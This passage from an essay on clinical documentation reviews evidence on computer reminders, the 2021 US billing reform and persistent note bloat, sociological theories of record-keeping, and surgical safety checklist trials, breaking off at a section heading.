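In the best-controlled study here, physicians acted more often when a computer reminded them. *Reminders to Physicians from an Introspective Computer Medical Record* (McDonald, Hui and colleagues, 1984) reports a two-year randomised trial in a general medicine clinic. Physicians wrote 1,490 rules, which the software applied to each patient's stored tests and treatments. It found reasons for action in 12,467 patients, such as being due for a test for hidden blood in the stool. The 61 residents who received reminders acted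 on 49% of these indications, compared with 29% for the 54 residents in the control group.

Some of the ignored indications were probably reasonable to ignore, since a rule cannot cover everything about a patient. Still, the gap is large, and random assignment makes it unlikely that one group simply had better doctors. The residents without reminders were missing things that their own profession's rules required. Hartzband and Groopman worry that doctors will think less when the page is already filled in, but doctors also forget things when they have to fill it in themselves.

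Later trials mostly agree. *Organizational interventions to implement improvements in patient care*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that prompts to clinicians improved testing or preventive care in 14 of 16 studies. Results for records are less consistent. Computerised records brought improvements in six of eight studies, but a separate review of eight studies on nursing record systems found no change in patient care or outcomes.

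A reminder can improve a doctor's decision without improving the doctor's reasoning. A resident may order a test because the computer suggests it, without thinking about the patient any differently. *Use of computer-based records, completeness of documentation* (1999) comes closer to measuring reasoning. Four experienced internists judged 50 notes on patients with chronic diseases, without knowing which physicians had used a computer record and which had used paper. They rated the computer users' notes as more complete and their documented decisions as more appropriate. But the computer users had volunteered for the system, so they may already have been more careful doctors, and the internists could judge only the decisions that were written down.

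The debate over structured and narrative notes is partly about which information belongs where. A fixed field works well for an allergy, but usually not for the reason a clinician doubts last month's diagnosis. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, accepts much of each side's argument. Standard medical terms can prevent inaccurate entries, and templates can make records more consistent and complete. But clinicians explain their reasoning and next steps in free text, and rigid drop-down lists may prevent them from telling the patient's whole story.

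Some newer software tries to provide both. *Clinical evaluation of MiADE* (2026) describes a system that processes clinicians' language and suggests diagnoses for them to add in structured form. After it was introduced, clinicians recorded an average of 0.90 problems or diagnoses per outpatient visit, up 36% from 0.67. But only 14 of the 40 clinicians who held outpatient visits received any suggestions, so the software may not explain most of the rise. Among those 14, the share of visits with at least one recorded problem rose from 49.6% to 54.0%. Patients noticed no change in the consultation. The system may well have improved the list of diagnoses, but these results don't show that doctors considered more of them.

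### How strong is this evidence?

The evidence on how doctors reason is much weaker than the evidence on what they write. Rule and colleagues measured millions of notes, but the finding that a computer record can influence notes after a doctor stops using it comes from one physician and five patients. That study used software very different from a modern EHR, and the reminder trial is even older. The reminder trial is the only randomised study here that measured decisions and reported its numbers in full, but it tested reminders rather than templates, copying or long notes.

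Recent studies have not established whether clinicians reason differently. *Exploring Physicians' Dual Perspectives on the Transition From Free Text* (2025) uses interviews and observation to study a move to structured entry, and deals largely with why physicians accept or resist it. *When better data meets better design* (2026) is about cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. Shah, Monkman and colleagues (2026) measured clinical performance as well as load in *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Family Physicians*. Performance is closer to reasoning, but with 16 participants, each completing two simulated video visits, their study could detect only large effects.

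Reasoning is also difficult to measure from the record. In one review that AHRQ describes, reviewers looked for signs of diagnostic uncertainty in notes, including words such as "probably", question marks, and visits that ended with several tests but no diagnosis. They could identify uncertainty this way with moderate reliability. But if a doctor writes "probably" less often after a change of software, the doctor may have become more certain, or the new software may lack a field for writing it.

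None of these studies isolates the effect of the billing rules on reasoning. Patel and colleagues worked where the American rules did not apply, and Varpio and colleagues studied a change of software. Payment could have affected reasoning indirectly, because companies designed American templates with billing in mind and doctors may then have followed those templates during visits. Each step is plausible, but none of these studies tested the whole sequence.

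It is reasonable to believe that a structured record can steer the questions doctors ask, especially doctors new to it, and that well-chosen prompts lead them to do useful things they would otherwise forget. The claim that billing rules made American doctors think worse is still a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to change the payment rule, leave the software alone, and study doctors' reasoning without relying on the note. *Using "Own-Point-of-View" Video and Stimulated Recall to Reveal Physician Thought Processes* (2026) describes one possible method, in which doctors watch video of their own work and explain what they were thinking. This method would probably still miss much of their tacit judgment.

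## What happened when the billing rules were relaxed in 2021?

Since 1 January 2021, American doctors have not been paid more for recording a longer history and examination in an office note, though they must still take the history and do the examination that the patient's problem requires. Doctors who bill by time rather than by decision-making can also count work they do outside the consultation that day. Before the change, only time face to face with the patient counted, according to *Association of Time-Based Billing With Evaluation and Management Revenue for Outpatient Visits*.

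For the patient with the three-week cough, writing "no weight loss" in the note no longer adds $35 to the payment. The doctor could probably bill level 4 for the original note, because the decision-making is now enough to support it.

In April 2021, doctors and software companies met at a summit co-hosted by the American College of Physicians (ACP) to agree on what a note could now leave out. ACP's *‘State of the Note’ summit outlines changes for E/M coding* (2021) lists the conclusions. The review of systems no longer needed its own section, because doctors could put any relevant answers in the account of the illness or the plan. Examination findings belonged in the note only if they were relevant and useful for the patient's care.

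### Billing changed at once, but notes did not

Nate Apathy, a health services researcher, and three colleagues compared the four months before the change with the four months after it. Their data covered all 303,547 American outpatient clinicians using Epic's software, at 389 organisations. Healio's *Billing code updates intended to reduce EHR time lead to ‘no meaningful changes’* gives their results. Level 3 visits fell by 2.4 percentage points, to 38.5% of the total. Level 4 visits rose by 0.9 points, to 40.9%, and level 5 visits, the most expensive, rose by 1.9 points, to 10.1%. The average note grew by 24 characters, or about four words, and clinicians spent about four seconds less on notes per visit.

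Some specialties changed their billing much more. Writing for Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Apathy reported that dermatologists billed 22% of visits at level 4 before the change and 34% after. He estimated that the shift in levels alone would raise payments to dermatologists by 12%, compared with 3% for primary care.

Part of this increase probably required no change in anyone's behaviour. A dermatologist who prescribes a drug for a rash has little reason to ask about ten body systems, so the old rules may often have kept the bill below the level that the decision-making justified. Once the history stopped counting toward the bill, the dermatologist could charge more for the same visit with the same note.

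Organisations could also change their billing centrally. *Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes* (Apathy, 2022), a talk given at a meeting on documentation burden, contrasted centralised changes with diffuse ones. A billing department can apply a new rule to every visit from the first day, but shorter notes depend on thousands of clinicians each deciding to write differently.

### The next two years

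Four months is a short time to change how one writes, so later studies are a fairer test. In *Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes in US Centers for Medicare*, Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2023) tracked the time 18,392 physicians spent on documentation per visit until the end of 2021. These physicians used software from Cerner, Epic's main competitor.

| Specialty | Minutes per visit, September–December 2020 | Change by January–April 2021 | Change by September–December 2021 |
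|---|---|---|---|
| Family medicine | 5.66 | 4.8 seconds more | 13.8 seconds less |
| Internal medicine | 5.99 | No significant change | 16.2 seconds less |
| Cardiology | 4.39 | No change | 12.6 seconds less |
| Orthopedics | 2.53 | No change | 6.6 seconds less |

CMS had predicted that the reform would save 19 seconds per visit, or about 16 hours a year for a doctor with 3,000 visits. None of the four specialties saved that much, and the small savings may not be due to the reform, because documentation time was already falling slightly before January 2021. In 2018, the head of CMS, Seema Verma, had estimated a larger saving of about 51 hours a year per clinician from an earlier version of the plan, according to Health Data Management's *CMS proposed rule reduces Evaluation and Management coding burden*.

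The growth in note length that Bartelt and colleagues found at Epic continued well after the reform. They analysed 1.7 billion notes by 166,318 clinicians and found that the average length rose 8.1%, from 4,628 characters in May 2020 to 5,002 in April 2023. Average writing time fell 11.1% over the same period, from 5.4 minutes per note to 4.8. Sam Butler, a doctor at Epic who worked on the analysis, suspects the fall in writing time was a fluke, according to Journal of AHIMA's *Despite Clinical Documentation Changes, Note Bloat Remains*.

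About 40% of the clinicians in Epic's data were writing shorter notes by 2023. They came from many specialties, so the work itself doesn't seem to require long notes. But some clinicians would write less over any three-year period, even without a reform, so the reform can't explain the whole 40%.

All three studies compare clinicians before and after the change, without a group that stayed under the old rules, and their baseline months fall in the first year of the pandemic. Time spent in the electronic record was growing in those years for other reasons. *National trends in oncology specialists’ EHR inbox work, 2019-2022* reports that cancer specialists' weekly time in the record rose 16.2% over the period. A trend like that could easily hide a small saving from the reform. A large drop in note length would be harder to hide, because the pandemic would have had to lengthen notes by nearly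 the same amount in the same weeks.

The old rules still applied to hospital visits until 2023, so hospital notes could have served as a comparison group. None of these three studies checked whether office notes changed relative to hospital notes.

### Hospitals that rewrote their templates

The reform reached hospital and emergency visits in January 2023, and Geisinger, a health system with nine emergency departments, changed its note templates that month. EB Medicine's *Did the new CMS 2023 documentation guidelines for Emergency Medicine reduce “note bloat”?* reports that the new templates used links in place of the patient's medical, surgical, family and social history and the laboratory and scan results that clinicians used to add to the note. The review of systems became optional. The average note shrank by 872 words, or about 40%, to 1,195. Yet clinicians' writing time did not change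 significantly, averaging 4.80 minutes per note in 2020 and 4.44 minutes in 2023.

Internal medicine residents at Wake Forest had a similar experience after their templates changed in April 2023. According to *Effects of Aligning Residency Note Templates with CMS Evaluation and Management Documentation Requirements*, their notes became 882 characters shorter on average, but the residents did not save a significant amount of time. All 17 interns who answered a survey liked the new templates.

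Cutting hundreds of words from emergency notes saved almost no time. Genes, Sills and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Note Bloat*, infer that much of the old text had come from templates, copying and automatic imports, so clinicians hadn't spent time typing it. Apathy had found the same pattern among office clinicians who shortened their notes in 2021. Shorter templates accounted for 55% to 64% of the reduction, and among those who wrote long notes, less copying accounted for another 27%. He warned that such changes were unlikely to save time. A shorter note may still save time for the next doctor who reads it, but these studies measured only the writer's time.

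At Geisinger and Wake Forest, the rule and the template both changed, so neither study can show what a new template would have done under the old rule. Still, office notes hardly changed on average after the 2021 rule change, when clinicians were left to update their own templates, whereas emergency notes shrank quickly when a health system updated the templates for them.

In 2021, one academic medical centre offered clinicians two shorter note templates for voluntary use, along with training and up to six reminder emails. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record-Based Intervention on Documentation Practices* reports on 64 of the centre's primary care clinicians. Their notes did not get significantly shorter overall, although they spent 0.84 minutes less on notes per appointment, a fall of 7.8%. Clinicians who used the new templates shortened their notes compared with those who did not. But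 they had chosen to use them, and the researchers counted anyone who tried a template even once as a user.

Of the 75 reasons clinicians gave for not using the main template, 34 were that they preferred their own template and 15 were that they had not known about the new one.

Billing patterns changed quickly again in 2023. In *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department*, Coleska, Meeker and colleagues (2025) compared billing at five emergency departments in the first three months of that year with the same months of 2021 and 2022. The share of visits billed at level 4 rose by about 7 percentage points, while the level 3 share fell by about 8. The share of critical care visits, whose billing rules the reform had not changed, did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that the departments were simply seeing sicker patients.

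### Why did the long notes persist?

Notes mostly didn't shrink after the fee rules changed, which is the best evidence that documentation habits can outlast the rule that encouraged them. The fee rules may still have helped make notes long in the first place. Doctors and software companies had spent 25 years building templates to satisfy those rules, and the reform didn't penalize doctors for keeping them. Keeping an old template was also easier than replacing it, which takes time and may feel risky.

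People close to the work most often give habit as the explanation. Butler told Journal of AHIMA that his profession had done "a great job" of teaching doctors that long notes paid best. In Today's Hospitalist's *How's it going with the new E/M inpatient coding changes?*, Jeffrey Sattler, a hospital doctor in Kansas City, described experienced colleagues who were still documenting the old way six months after the old rules ended. These are impressions, and a better test would be whether doctors who trained after the reform write shorter notes than older colleagues who use the same templates.

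More data supports the template explanation. In Epic's figures, organisations that cut their use of copying and automatic text also cut their average note length, which fits the results from Geisinger and Wake Forest. This explanation overlaps with habit, because doctors set up many of the templates for themselves years ago and would rather keep them.

**Fear of audits** is also a plausible explanation, because the reform changed what auditors look for but kept the audits. The doctors' meeting in 2021 had concluded that clinicians billing by time could record their time elsewhere in the software instead of in the note. Two years later, CMS announced that its reviewers would use the medical record to check the time doctors claimed. Report on Medicare Compliance's *CMS Eyes Time-Based Visits* (2023) quotes an attorney who thought this made both the credibility and the volume of documentation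 more important. Butler thinks many doctors also doubt that insurers will accept shorter notes.

But close inspection does not always lead to long notes. In 2023, coders at St. Dominic, a hospital in Mississippi, were auditing every chart in the hospital doctors' group, yet the group had replaced its templates with ones focused on the patient's current problems. The auditors were now checking decision-making, so a list of normal findings would not have helped.

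The role of lawsuit fears is harder to assess because none of these studies tests it directly. The reform did not change malpractice law, so doctors who wrote long notes to protect themselves from lawsuits had no reason to stop. Geisinger's experience suggests that this fear can be overcome, at least when a health system makes the decision and the information stays one click away.

**Other insurers' rules** explain less than one might expect. Apathy points out that the billing changes applied to all payers, not just Medicare, so doctors no longer had to write the old kind of visit note for privately insured patients. But insurers still use notes for other purposes, such as deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance, and private Medicare plans still gain from extra diagnoses.

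### Did the work become easier anyway?

Christine Sinsky, a vice president of the American Medical Association (AMA), which developed the new rules, wrote an editorial on Apathy's study. She objected to judging the rules by the length of notes and the time spent on them, which "are not perfect proxies of burden". She argued that it was a relief for doctors to no longer have to fit a patient's history into a set of bullet points and count organ systems, even if the note took just as long. She also suggested that many physicians might be billing by time because it seemed simpler, but in a 2021 survey that Megan Adamson presented alongside Apathy's talk, only 10% of family physicians relied mainly on time, while 58% relied mainly on decision-making.

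Sinsky called for interviews with physicians and studies of note quality, according to Medical Xpress' *New AMA billing guidelines may not yet ease burden of EHR time* (2022). She later helped test her argument in *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 87 primary care physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Of these, 84% reported that the reform had decreased their time and effort on the review of systems, and 41% reported a decrease for the history of the illness and the examination. Only 5% reported a decrease for the assessment and plan, which the reform had not targeted. If the physicians had just felt better about paperwork in general, more of them would probably have reported a decrease there too.

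But the software's logs showed that median documentation time fell by only about a minute per visit, from 31.6 to 30.4 minutes, a drop on the edge of statistical significance. Physicians who felt they were spending less time and effort were no more likely than others to have cut their measured time. Perhaps the work had become less tedious without becoming shorter, as Sinsky had argued, or perhaps physicians were using the time to write something more useful. On a scale from 1 (documenting mainly for billing) to 10 (documenting mainly for patient care), the average answer rose from 5.7 in 2020 to 6.3 in 2022.

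These results give Sinsky's argument some support, but the survey asked about time and effort in the same question, so it cannot separate the two. The AMA also paid for the study, and UCSF had put a lot of work into training its physicians on the new rules. Doctors elsewhere were less positive. In the family physicians' survey, 39% said the reform had reduced their burden. At the academic centre that offered new templates, 55% of primary care clinicians saw the reform as an opportunity to reduce the burden, but only 28% were satisfied with the time they spent documenting.

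## Why does a duty to record work change the work?

American doctors kept writing long notes after 2021, when their fees stopped depending on the length of the patient history, so payment cannot fully explain why the notes are long. Economists and sociologists have studied similar behaviour in schools, welfare offices, law schools and psychiatric clinics. Their research suggests that a duty to record work can change it in four ways. People may put more effort into whatever the record captures. They may write with a particular reader in mind. Organisations may rearrange themselves so that outsiders can inspect them. Work that the record leaves out may stop getting time and money.

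### Effort moves to what the record captures

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay someone when only some parts of their job can be measured. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. One teacher in South Carolina had already given students the answers to a state test to get a better performance rating.

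A small example, simpler than their model, shows how the argument works. Suppose a professional divides effort between recorded work, r, and unrecorded work, u. Each unit of recorded work earns a reward, w, which could be money or protection from blame. Each unit of unrecorded work earns only inner motivation, m, such as the satisfaction of doing the job well. The cost of all this effort is:

r²/2 + u²/2 + kru

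The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the last. The number k, between −1 and 1, measures how the two kinds of work affect each other. Doing more of one makes the other easier if k is negative and harder if k is positive, perhaps because both have to fit into the same 20-minute appointment.

The professional chooses r and u to get the most reward and satisfaction after subtracting the cost. At the best choice, one more unit of either kind of work costs exactly as much as it brings in:

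w = r + ku  
m = u + kr

Solving these two equations for unrecorded work gives:

u = (m − kw)/(1 − k²)

The table sets m at 1 and raises the reward for recorded work from 0.5 to 1.5.

| How the two kinds of work interact | Reward, w | Recorded work, r | Unrecorded work, u |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (k = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| They compete (k = 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| They help each other (k = −0.5) | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
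| They help each other (k = −0.5) | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

When recorded and unrecorded work compete, the higher reward cuts unrecorded work by two thirds, even though the professional works harder overall. When they help each other, the same reward raises unrecorded work by 40%. If k is zero, the reward has no effect on unrecorded work.

The effect of a duty to record work depends on whether recording helps people's judgment or takes time from it. A person with 15 seconds to check each AI output can only write down reasons by checking less. But a hiring manager who has to record a view of a candidate before seeing the AI's score must first form one, which probably improves the decision. The effect can also depend on how much a single task requires someone to write, since two sentences of reasons may clarify a doctor's thinking but two pages may use up the time for it.

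Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that employers should reward measurable work less when it competes with work they can't measure, and that a fixed wage is sometimes best. They used this to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and annoying. The homeowner also wants courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to put in a contract, and a bonus for speed would draw the builder away from both.

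They also suggested giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Medical scribes are a partial example. A scribe can write down that the doctor listened to the patient's lungs, but the reasons for a diagnosis still have to come from the doctor.

The model treats inner motivation, m, as fixed, which may be wrong. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, points to behavioural studies in which excessive control crowded out people's good motives, and lists this among the standard criticisms of auditing in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019). In the example where the two kinds of work help each other, the higher reward would not increase unrecorded work if it also halved m.

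People can also produce a record without doing the work it describes. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this, and note that an employer should weaken the reward if people waste effort manipulating the measure. But a doctor using a template can add a normal finding to a note with almost no effort, so longer notes are poor evidence that effort has moved from patients to paperwork.

The more serious difficulty is that nobody observes k directly. A supporter of the model can infer that k was positive if unrecorded work falls and negative if it rises. A fair test requires predicting the sign of k in advance and then measuring unrecorded work some other way, such as by having observers watch it. If a recording duty clearly took time out of a full day and observers found no loss of unrecorded work, that would count against the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought the model best suited to piece rates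 and commissions, and admitted that they were stretching it to cover other cases. Applying it to a salaried manager who mainly wants to avoid trouble stretches it further.

### People write for the readers they expect

In the 1960s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel wanted to know how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles chose which applicants to treat. The clinic's folders were a poor source because they often lacked basic facts such as the patient's occupation. *"Good" organizational reasons for "bad" clinic records* (1967), which Garfinkel wrote with Egon Bittner, explains why these facts were missing.

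They argued that carelessness was not the main cause. Staff had patients to see and could not know what a future researcher would ask, so it made little sense to spend time answering in advance. Staff also had reason to be careful about what they wrote, since a reader might later use it to judge them.

Garfinkel and Bittner distinguished two ways to read a clinic folder. An outsider might read it like a bank ledger, expecting to reconstruct each transaction from the entries alone. The folders that staff wrote worked more like evidence of a contract, which could show, if anyone asked, that the clinic had met its obligations to the patient. An entry such as "seen, will follow up" would be nearly useless in a ledger, but a colleague who knows the clinic can tell what probably happened, and whoever wrote it can explain the details if there is a complaint.

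This contradicts a traditional view in archival theory, described by Trace (2002) in *What is Recorded is Never Simply 'What Happened'*, that records are impartial because people create them while getting something done, not for posterity. Staff often expect somebody to read the record later. Zimmerman (1969), in *Record keeping and the Intake process in a Public Welfare Agency*, argued that records matter largely because people regard them as official, authoritative accounts. A caseworker who knows that a sentence will have this status has a reason to think about how it will look.

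Some people respond to a duty to record their work by keeping two records. Ngin, in *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, found that nurses produced both administrative and clinical documents. Most of the administrative documents went into the patient's medical record, but most of the clinical ones, which the nurses found more useful, did not. An auditor who read only the medical record would miss much of the information the nurses relied on.

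The psychologist Ginsberg draws on Garfinkel to argue that distorted psychiatric records are short-sighted adaptations to the clinician's surroundings. Ginsberg wants clinicians to take a longer view, and payers and accrediting bodies to anticipate how their demands for data will affect what clinicians write.

People can write too much, as well as too little, because of who they expect to read the record. Heath and Luff (2009), in *Documents and professional practice*, reversed Garfinkel's title and wrote of "bad" organisational reasons for "good" clinical records. The emergency notes that listed 14 body systems, when recordings confirmed about five, would be an example. They looked complete, and a payer would probably have accepted them.

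That flexibility is also the argument's main weakness. If the expected reader explains both the missing occupation and the unexamined ear, it is hard to think of a record the theory could not explain. A researcher can usually find a "good reason" for a gap afterwards, but a clerk who couldn't be bothered would leave the same gap.

A better test is to change who reads the record while keeping the software and payment the same, and to predict beforehand which parts of the record will change. The study of cancer doctors whose patients gained access to their notes comes close to this test, but it gives weak support at best, because only the progress notes grew significantly, even though patients could also read the first-visit notes and letters.

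### Organisations make themselves auditable

Garfinkel's clinicians adjusted their entries, and Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that whole organisations adjust to being audited. Since the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America had spread from finance to medicine, the environment, teaching and many other areas. Auditors can seldom watch the work itself, so they tend to examine the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation therefore needs a system that an auditor can examine.

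In a university teaching audit, for example, the auditors will not sit through every lecture, but they may ask for written aims for each course and for minutes showing that the department discussed its student feedback. To prepare, the department might appoint somebody to produce these documents and schedule a meeting so that there will be minutes. Lecturers might then plan courses around aims that they can state in a form. The auditors could find the system in good order whether the teaching gets better or worse.

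In the 2019 article, Power tries to explain why such systems keep growing even though the people inside them complain so much. Staff first turn what they do into simple, standard traces, such as a completed checklist. Managers then combine the traces into reports on performance. After enough repetition, staff come to treat the reports as facts about their work, even if they know how much the checklist leaves out. They also start making checklists for other things. Power accepts that this can do some good, because an aim such as diversity or sustainability may get little attention until somebody has to report on it.

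The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder (2007) studied how American law schools responded to the rankings published by the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. They used the word "reactivity" for changes in behaviour that happen because someone is measuring it. Law schools moved money towards things that counted in the ranking, and the jobs of admissions and careers staff changed to suit. Some schools put students with weaker test scores into part-time programmes, because the ranking counted only the scores of full-time students. Small differences in rank could also lead to real differences between schools, because a school that dropped a few places for no good reason might attract weaker applicants the next year.

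Schools can resist the ranking only to a degree. In late 2022, Yale and then most of the other leading law schools stopped cooperating with U.S. News, but the magazine kept ranking them. Bloomberg Government's *Law School Boycott of U.S. News Ranking Is a Big Nothing Burger* quotes Yale's complaint that the rankings "disincentivize programs that support public interest careers", which is largely what Espeland and Sauder would have predicted. The boycott did little harm to the schools' reputations. According to TaxProf Blog, the average score that the 62 boycotting schools received from their peers fell by 0.043 points, compared with less than 0.01 for the others. A study reported by Patrice (2024), in *Students Just Don't Care About U.S. News Law School Rankings Anymore*, suggests that rankings may now matter less to applicants, which would give schools less reason to react to them.

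Maltby (2007) criticises Power's thesis more sharply in *There is no such thing as audit society*, complaining that Power's 1994 essay on the audit society never defines an audit and shows an "aversion to empirics". The essay is also hard to challenge, because Power treats it as a sign of anxiety if the public finds audits reassuring, and anyone who defends audits risks looking gullible. In a later paper, Power proposed that research should concentrate on evidence of negative consequences, but such research will find some whether or not audits do more harm than good.

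Maltby also cites a study of public management in eight countries by Hood and colleagues (2004), which found that the role of audit had declined rather than grown dramatically. They suggested that Power's thesis was a textbook case of "selection on the dependent variable", or choosing cases because they already show the effect. Some audits also reveal things the client would rather not publicise. In 1997, an audit that Nike had paid for disclosed lethal dangers to workers at a factory in Vietnam.

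Maltby's paper is a polemic, and its suggestion that professionals complain about audits because they dislike being accountable is no better supported than Power's claims. The objection about evidence is fair, though. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) takes up three weaknesses critics had raised: the focus on the United Kingdom, the selection of cases, and the lack of an account of how the effects persist. Power offers the model of checklists and reports as an answer. The model helps explain how the effects persist, but only comparisons between audited and unaudited organisations can address the selection of cases.

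Such comparisons could weaken Power's argument. Audited organisations might meet a new duty from records they already keep, without new staff or procedures, or similar unaudited organisations might add just as much paperwork. Espeland and Sauder had no unranked group either, because the magazine ranks nearly every accredited law school in the country. Their evidence is still easier to interpret than Power's, since a school that moves students into the programme the ranking ignores is probably responding to the ranking.

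### Work without a category gets overlooked

Law schools had a reason to neglect whatever the ranking formula left out. The sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss (1999) described a less deliberate kind of neglect, in which managers do not notice the work. Sometimes they overlook the worker, as employers often do with cleaners. In other cases, everyone sees the worker but takes much of the work for granted. Nurses, for example, calm frightened patients, chase late test results and notice when two doctors have given conflicting instructions. Strauss called fitting people's tasks together "articulation work". People easily overlook it because nothing goes wrong when it succeeds.

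A group of nurses at the University of Iowa tried to make this work visible by classifying it. Their Nursing Interventions Classification, which Geoffrey Bowker and Star describe in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), names hundreds of things nurses do, from managing a wound to using humour with a patient. American hospitals have commonly included nursing in the price of the room, but once an activity has a name and a code, a hospital can count it and a researcher can study whether it helps. The hospital can also see what it is likely to lose if it cuts nursing staff.

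But the list could not fully meet all the nurses' needs. They needed categories uniform enough to compare hospitals, detailed enough to show what nurses did, and loose enough to leave room for judgment. More detail also made it easier for a manager to time each task and ask why it had taken so long, so the nurses had some reason to leave parts of their work off the list.

Leaving something out of a record can affect the care as well as the credit for it. *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record* argues that a record helps make the patient and the clinic what they are, as well as representing them. If a ward's software has a field for pain but none for fear, for example, the staff will probably discuss pain more often at handover.

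AI logs could have similar gaps. A log that records only "accept" or "override" leaves out the time a radiologist spent checking, or a warning to a colleague that the tool does badly on patients with old injuries. A manager who used that log to set staffing levels might conclude that checking takes almost no time.

This argument is hard to test because researchers have to measure work that the usual records leave out. Work can also disappear from a record and continue on the ward, as it did with Ngin's nurses, who relied on documents that mostly stayed out of the official file. An experienced ward manager may know how long it takes to calm a patient and plan for it. The argument would look weak if observers timed the unlisted tasks before and after a new classification and found that those tasks still got as much time and staff. Bowker and Star describe how nurses built the classification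 and what they disagreed over, but do not provide such measurements.

### What should happen when a recording duty ends?

The four explanations are hard to tell apart while a duty is in force, because all of them can account for a long record and less attention to everything else. They differ more in what they predict will happen after the duty ends.

In the effort model, people respond to the current reward, so if w falls from 1.5 back to 0.5 and the two kinds of work compete, unrecorded work should recover from 0.33 to 1 as soon as people notice the change. If people are writing for readers, they should keep doing so as long as any reader they worry about remains. If the organisation has rebuilt itself around inspection, the templates and compliance staff will outlast the rule. Work that managers never noticed may be the slowest to return, because they have no reason to restore it.

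Long notes persisted after the 2021 billing reform, while change came quickly at Geisinger once the health system had rewritten the templates. Both findings fit the explanations based on readers and organisations better than the effort model.

The effort model fits the evidence better when judged by effort instead of note length, because leaving an old template unchanged takes no effort. Most physicians in the University of California survey reported spending less time and effort on the review of systems. But the studies of the reform did not observe visits, so it is unknown whether doctors put any of the effort they saved into listening to patients or examining them.

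## When have mandatory records and checks improved the work?

The best argument for making skilled people check and record their work is that they often skip steps they themselves consider essential. In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to New Delhi tracked six basic safety steps in surgery, such as giving an antibiotic in the hour before the incision, confirming the patient's identity aloud and counting the sponges afterwards. Staff took all six steps for only 34% of patients. Tacit judgment doesn't justify these omissions, because experience gives surgeons no reason to skip a step such as counting the sponges.

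Requirements can also protect people who depend on the work but cannot watch it. For example, a patient under anaesthetic cannot ask whether all the surgical sponges have been removed, and a shareholder cannot see who approves the company's payments.

### A checklist for surgery

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, reported these figures and tested a remedy, a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, just before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. At each hospital, a local leader learned where staff were falling short, fitted the checklist into their routine and introduced it to them.

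The share of patients who got all six steps rose to 57%. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

It is less clear how the checklist achieved this. At one hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, which could explain why wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Another hospital was already taking all six steps for 94% of its patients and did no better on them afterwards, yet its complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team introductions and briefings may have helped, though the researchers could not measure this. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study, and there were no comparison hospitals without the checklist.

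The results in Ontario were much less impressive. From July 2010, the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals before they adopted a checklist with about 106,000 afterwards. Deaths in hospital or within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, even though hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after that.

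The checklist may still have saved lives in Ontario. The results are compatible with anything from about a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more deaths, but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues found. If the checklist caused the small drop in deaths, it prevented about 60 in three months. The Ontario patients were also at lower risk. About 60% had day surgery and a fifth had eye operations, so few would have died with or without a checklist. But even among patients who stayed in hospital, the fall in the death rate from 1.71% to 1.58% was not statistically significant.

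Critics writing for Longwoods, a Canadian health care publisher, objected to the study's methods and worried that it would do patients a disservice. Two of them had worked on the eight-hospital study.

A randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals provides better evidence that the checklist can work. For *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist in five surgical specialties, one at a time and in random order, so they could compare specialties that had started using it with those that had not. Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

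The 11.5% covers only operations in which staff completed all three parts of the checklist. Teams may have been more likely to complete it in calm, routine cases, which would make the checklist look more effective than it was. But when the researchers included every operation after the checklist was introduced, complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points, compared with 8.4 points when staff completed the checklist.

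*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compares 14 hospitals in South Carolina that completed a voluntary checklist programme with 44 that did not. Between 2010 and 2013, the death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the 14 hospitals. At the other 44 it went from 3.50% to 3.71%, which was not a significant change. Death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme. A hospital that volunteers for a safety programme and finishes it probably has committed leaders, so the result is a poor guide to what a mandate would do elsewhere.

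Results across the wider research are mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies that appeared before the South Carolina results, found that complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that measured them. Deaths fell significantly in 4 of 18 studies, and none of those 4 was in a developed country. Many hospitals also trained their teams when they introduced the checklist, so the training may explain some of the improvement.

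### Ticked boxes and spoken checks

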